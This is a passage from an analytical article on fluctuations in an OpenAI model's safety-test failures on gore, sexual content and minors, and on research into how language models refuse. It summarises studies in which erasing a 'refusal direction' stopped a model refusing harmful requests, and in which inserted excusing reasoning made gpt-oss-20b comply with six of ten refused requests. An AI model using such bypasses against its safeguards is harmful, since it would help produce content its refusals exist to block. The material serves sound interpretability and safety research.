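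OpenAI has not explained the dip. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, it marked the declines on gore and sexual content as statistically significant, but not the one on minors. It described its safety approach as similar to that for previous models. Its description of the training data can't explain a dip this large, because it is almost the same as in the GPT-5 card nine months earlier. In both, the company says it uses public, licensed and user-provided information and applies classifiers to limit harmful material, including sexual content involving minors.

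OpenAI ran the tests without product filters, so the change was in the model. Filling the test with the model's failures in general use can't explain the dip, because the dip already appeared in the card published at launch, before OpenAI could have done this. Pretraining probably didn't cause the recovery, because it takes too long. OpenAI's regular updates to GPT-4o used new post-training, and the May update probably did too.

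Any account of what changed in post-training is a guess. OpenAI may have rewarded more vivid writing or fewer refusals, which would affect gore and sexual content more than requests for help with a crime. GPT-5.5 Instant was also the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and cybersecurity, so the company may have concentrated its safety training on dangerous assistance. Either change, or both together, could produce the pattern. OpenAI may not know the cause either, because it has said it often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one update.

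Demand is a poor explanation for the dip, because a company that had loosened these categories to please customers would have had little reason to reverse the change within weeks. Still, failures rose again with GPT-5.6 Sol, by 6.2 points on gore and 5.6 points on sexual content. If OpenAI was trying to make its models less restrictive in their writing, that effort may keep moving the two categories in the same direction.

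A longer record gives some support for shared causes within pairs of similar categories. OpenAI's two cards cover six successive model changes between GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sexual categories moved in the same direction as each other in five of the six changes, as did the two illicit categories. Every other pair among these four categories and gore moved in the same direction in only two to four. Gore and sexual content did so in three, so their joint fall and recovery was not a regular pattern.

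Six changes are few. Two unrelated categories would agree in at least five of six about 11% of the time:

$$\frac{6 + 1}{2^6} \approx 0.11.$$

Some of the changes were small enough to be noise. But the two sexual categories have similar content, as do the two illicit ones, and these pairs are the most likely to share training examples.

The same training can affect harm categories differently. OpenAI applied safe-completion training across subjects in GPT-5, and the fast model improved on illicit requests but got worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI says the method helps with requests whose intent is ambiguous. That describes many requests about crime but few requests for hateful threats, so the training could help much more with crime than with hate.

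### One refusal mechanism or several

How easily compliance can diverge between categories also depends on how a model refuses. If a model used one internal mechanism for all refusals, weakening it should raise compliance in every category. Arditi and colleagues found evidence for something like this in 2024. They took the difference between a model's average internal activity on requests it refused and on requests it accepted, which gave a single direction, or pattern of activity. When they erased this direction, the model stopped refusing harmful requests.

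Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined what activates this mechanism in four open models. The main experiment, on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, used 42 pairs of matched requests that the model judged differently in moral terms. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the model's internal activity from one request in each pair to the other and measured how much its refusal and moral judgement shifted.

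Copying more of the activity that represents moral content increased the effect on judgement from 5% to 66% of the maximum, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend mainly on a narrow signal that a request is harmful, not on the model's broader representation of moral content.

The other models didn't all work this way:

- In Llama 3.1, refusal depended on broad moral content about as much as judgement did.
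- The result for Qwen2.5 was inconclusive.
- OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b seemed to depend on the harm signal, though the evidence was only a correlation. Its decision could also be reversed. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that excused a harmful request, the model complied with six of ten requests that it had been refusing.

A single mechanism of this kind would make divergence harder but wouldn't prevent it. Training that strengthened the signal for plainly harmful requests, such as those for ransomware, could raise refusals of those requests without affecting requests for a bloody battle scene, which may barely register as harmful. Many parts of OLMo-3 also contribute to the decision, and training could change some of their contributions without changing others. The most influential attention head, a component that passes information between words, accounted for about 12%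 of the effect that Reblitz-Richardson traced, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%.

The mechanism also formed mostly during post-training. Its similarity to anything in the pretrained version of OLMo-3 was only 0.155, where 1 means identical, while the model's representation of moral content had formed almost completely during pretraining. This fits the fast recovery of GPT-5.5 Instant, since a company can repeat post-training far more quickly than pretraining.

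The study is a preprint by a single author, the models are small, and in one test OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most seriously harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson also did not separate the results by harm category, so it is unclear whether gore and weapons requests trigger refusal through the same signal. OpenAI could find out for GPT-5.5 Instant by comparing the model's internal activity on gore prompts before and after the May update, but outsiders can't because the company has not released the model.
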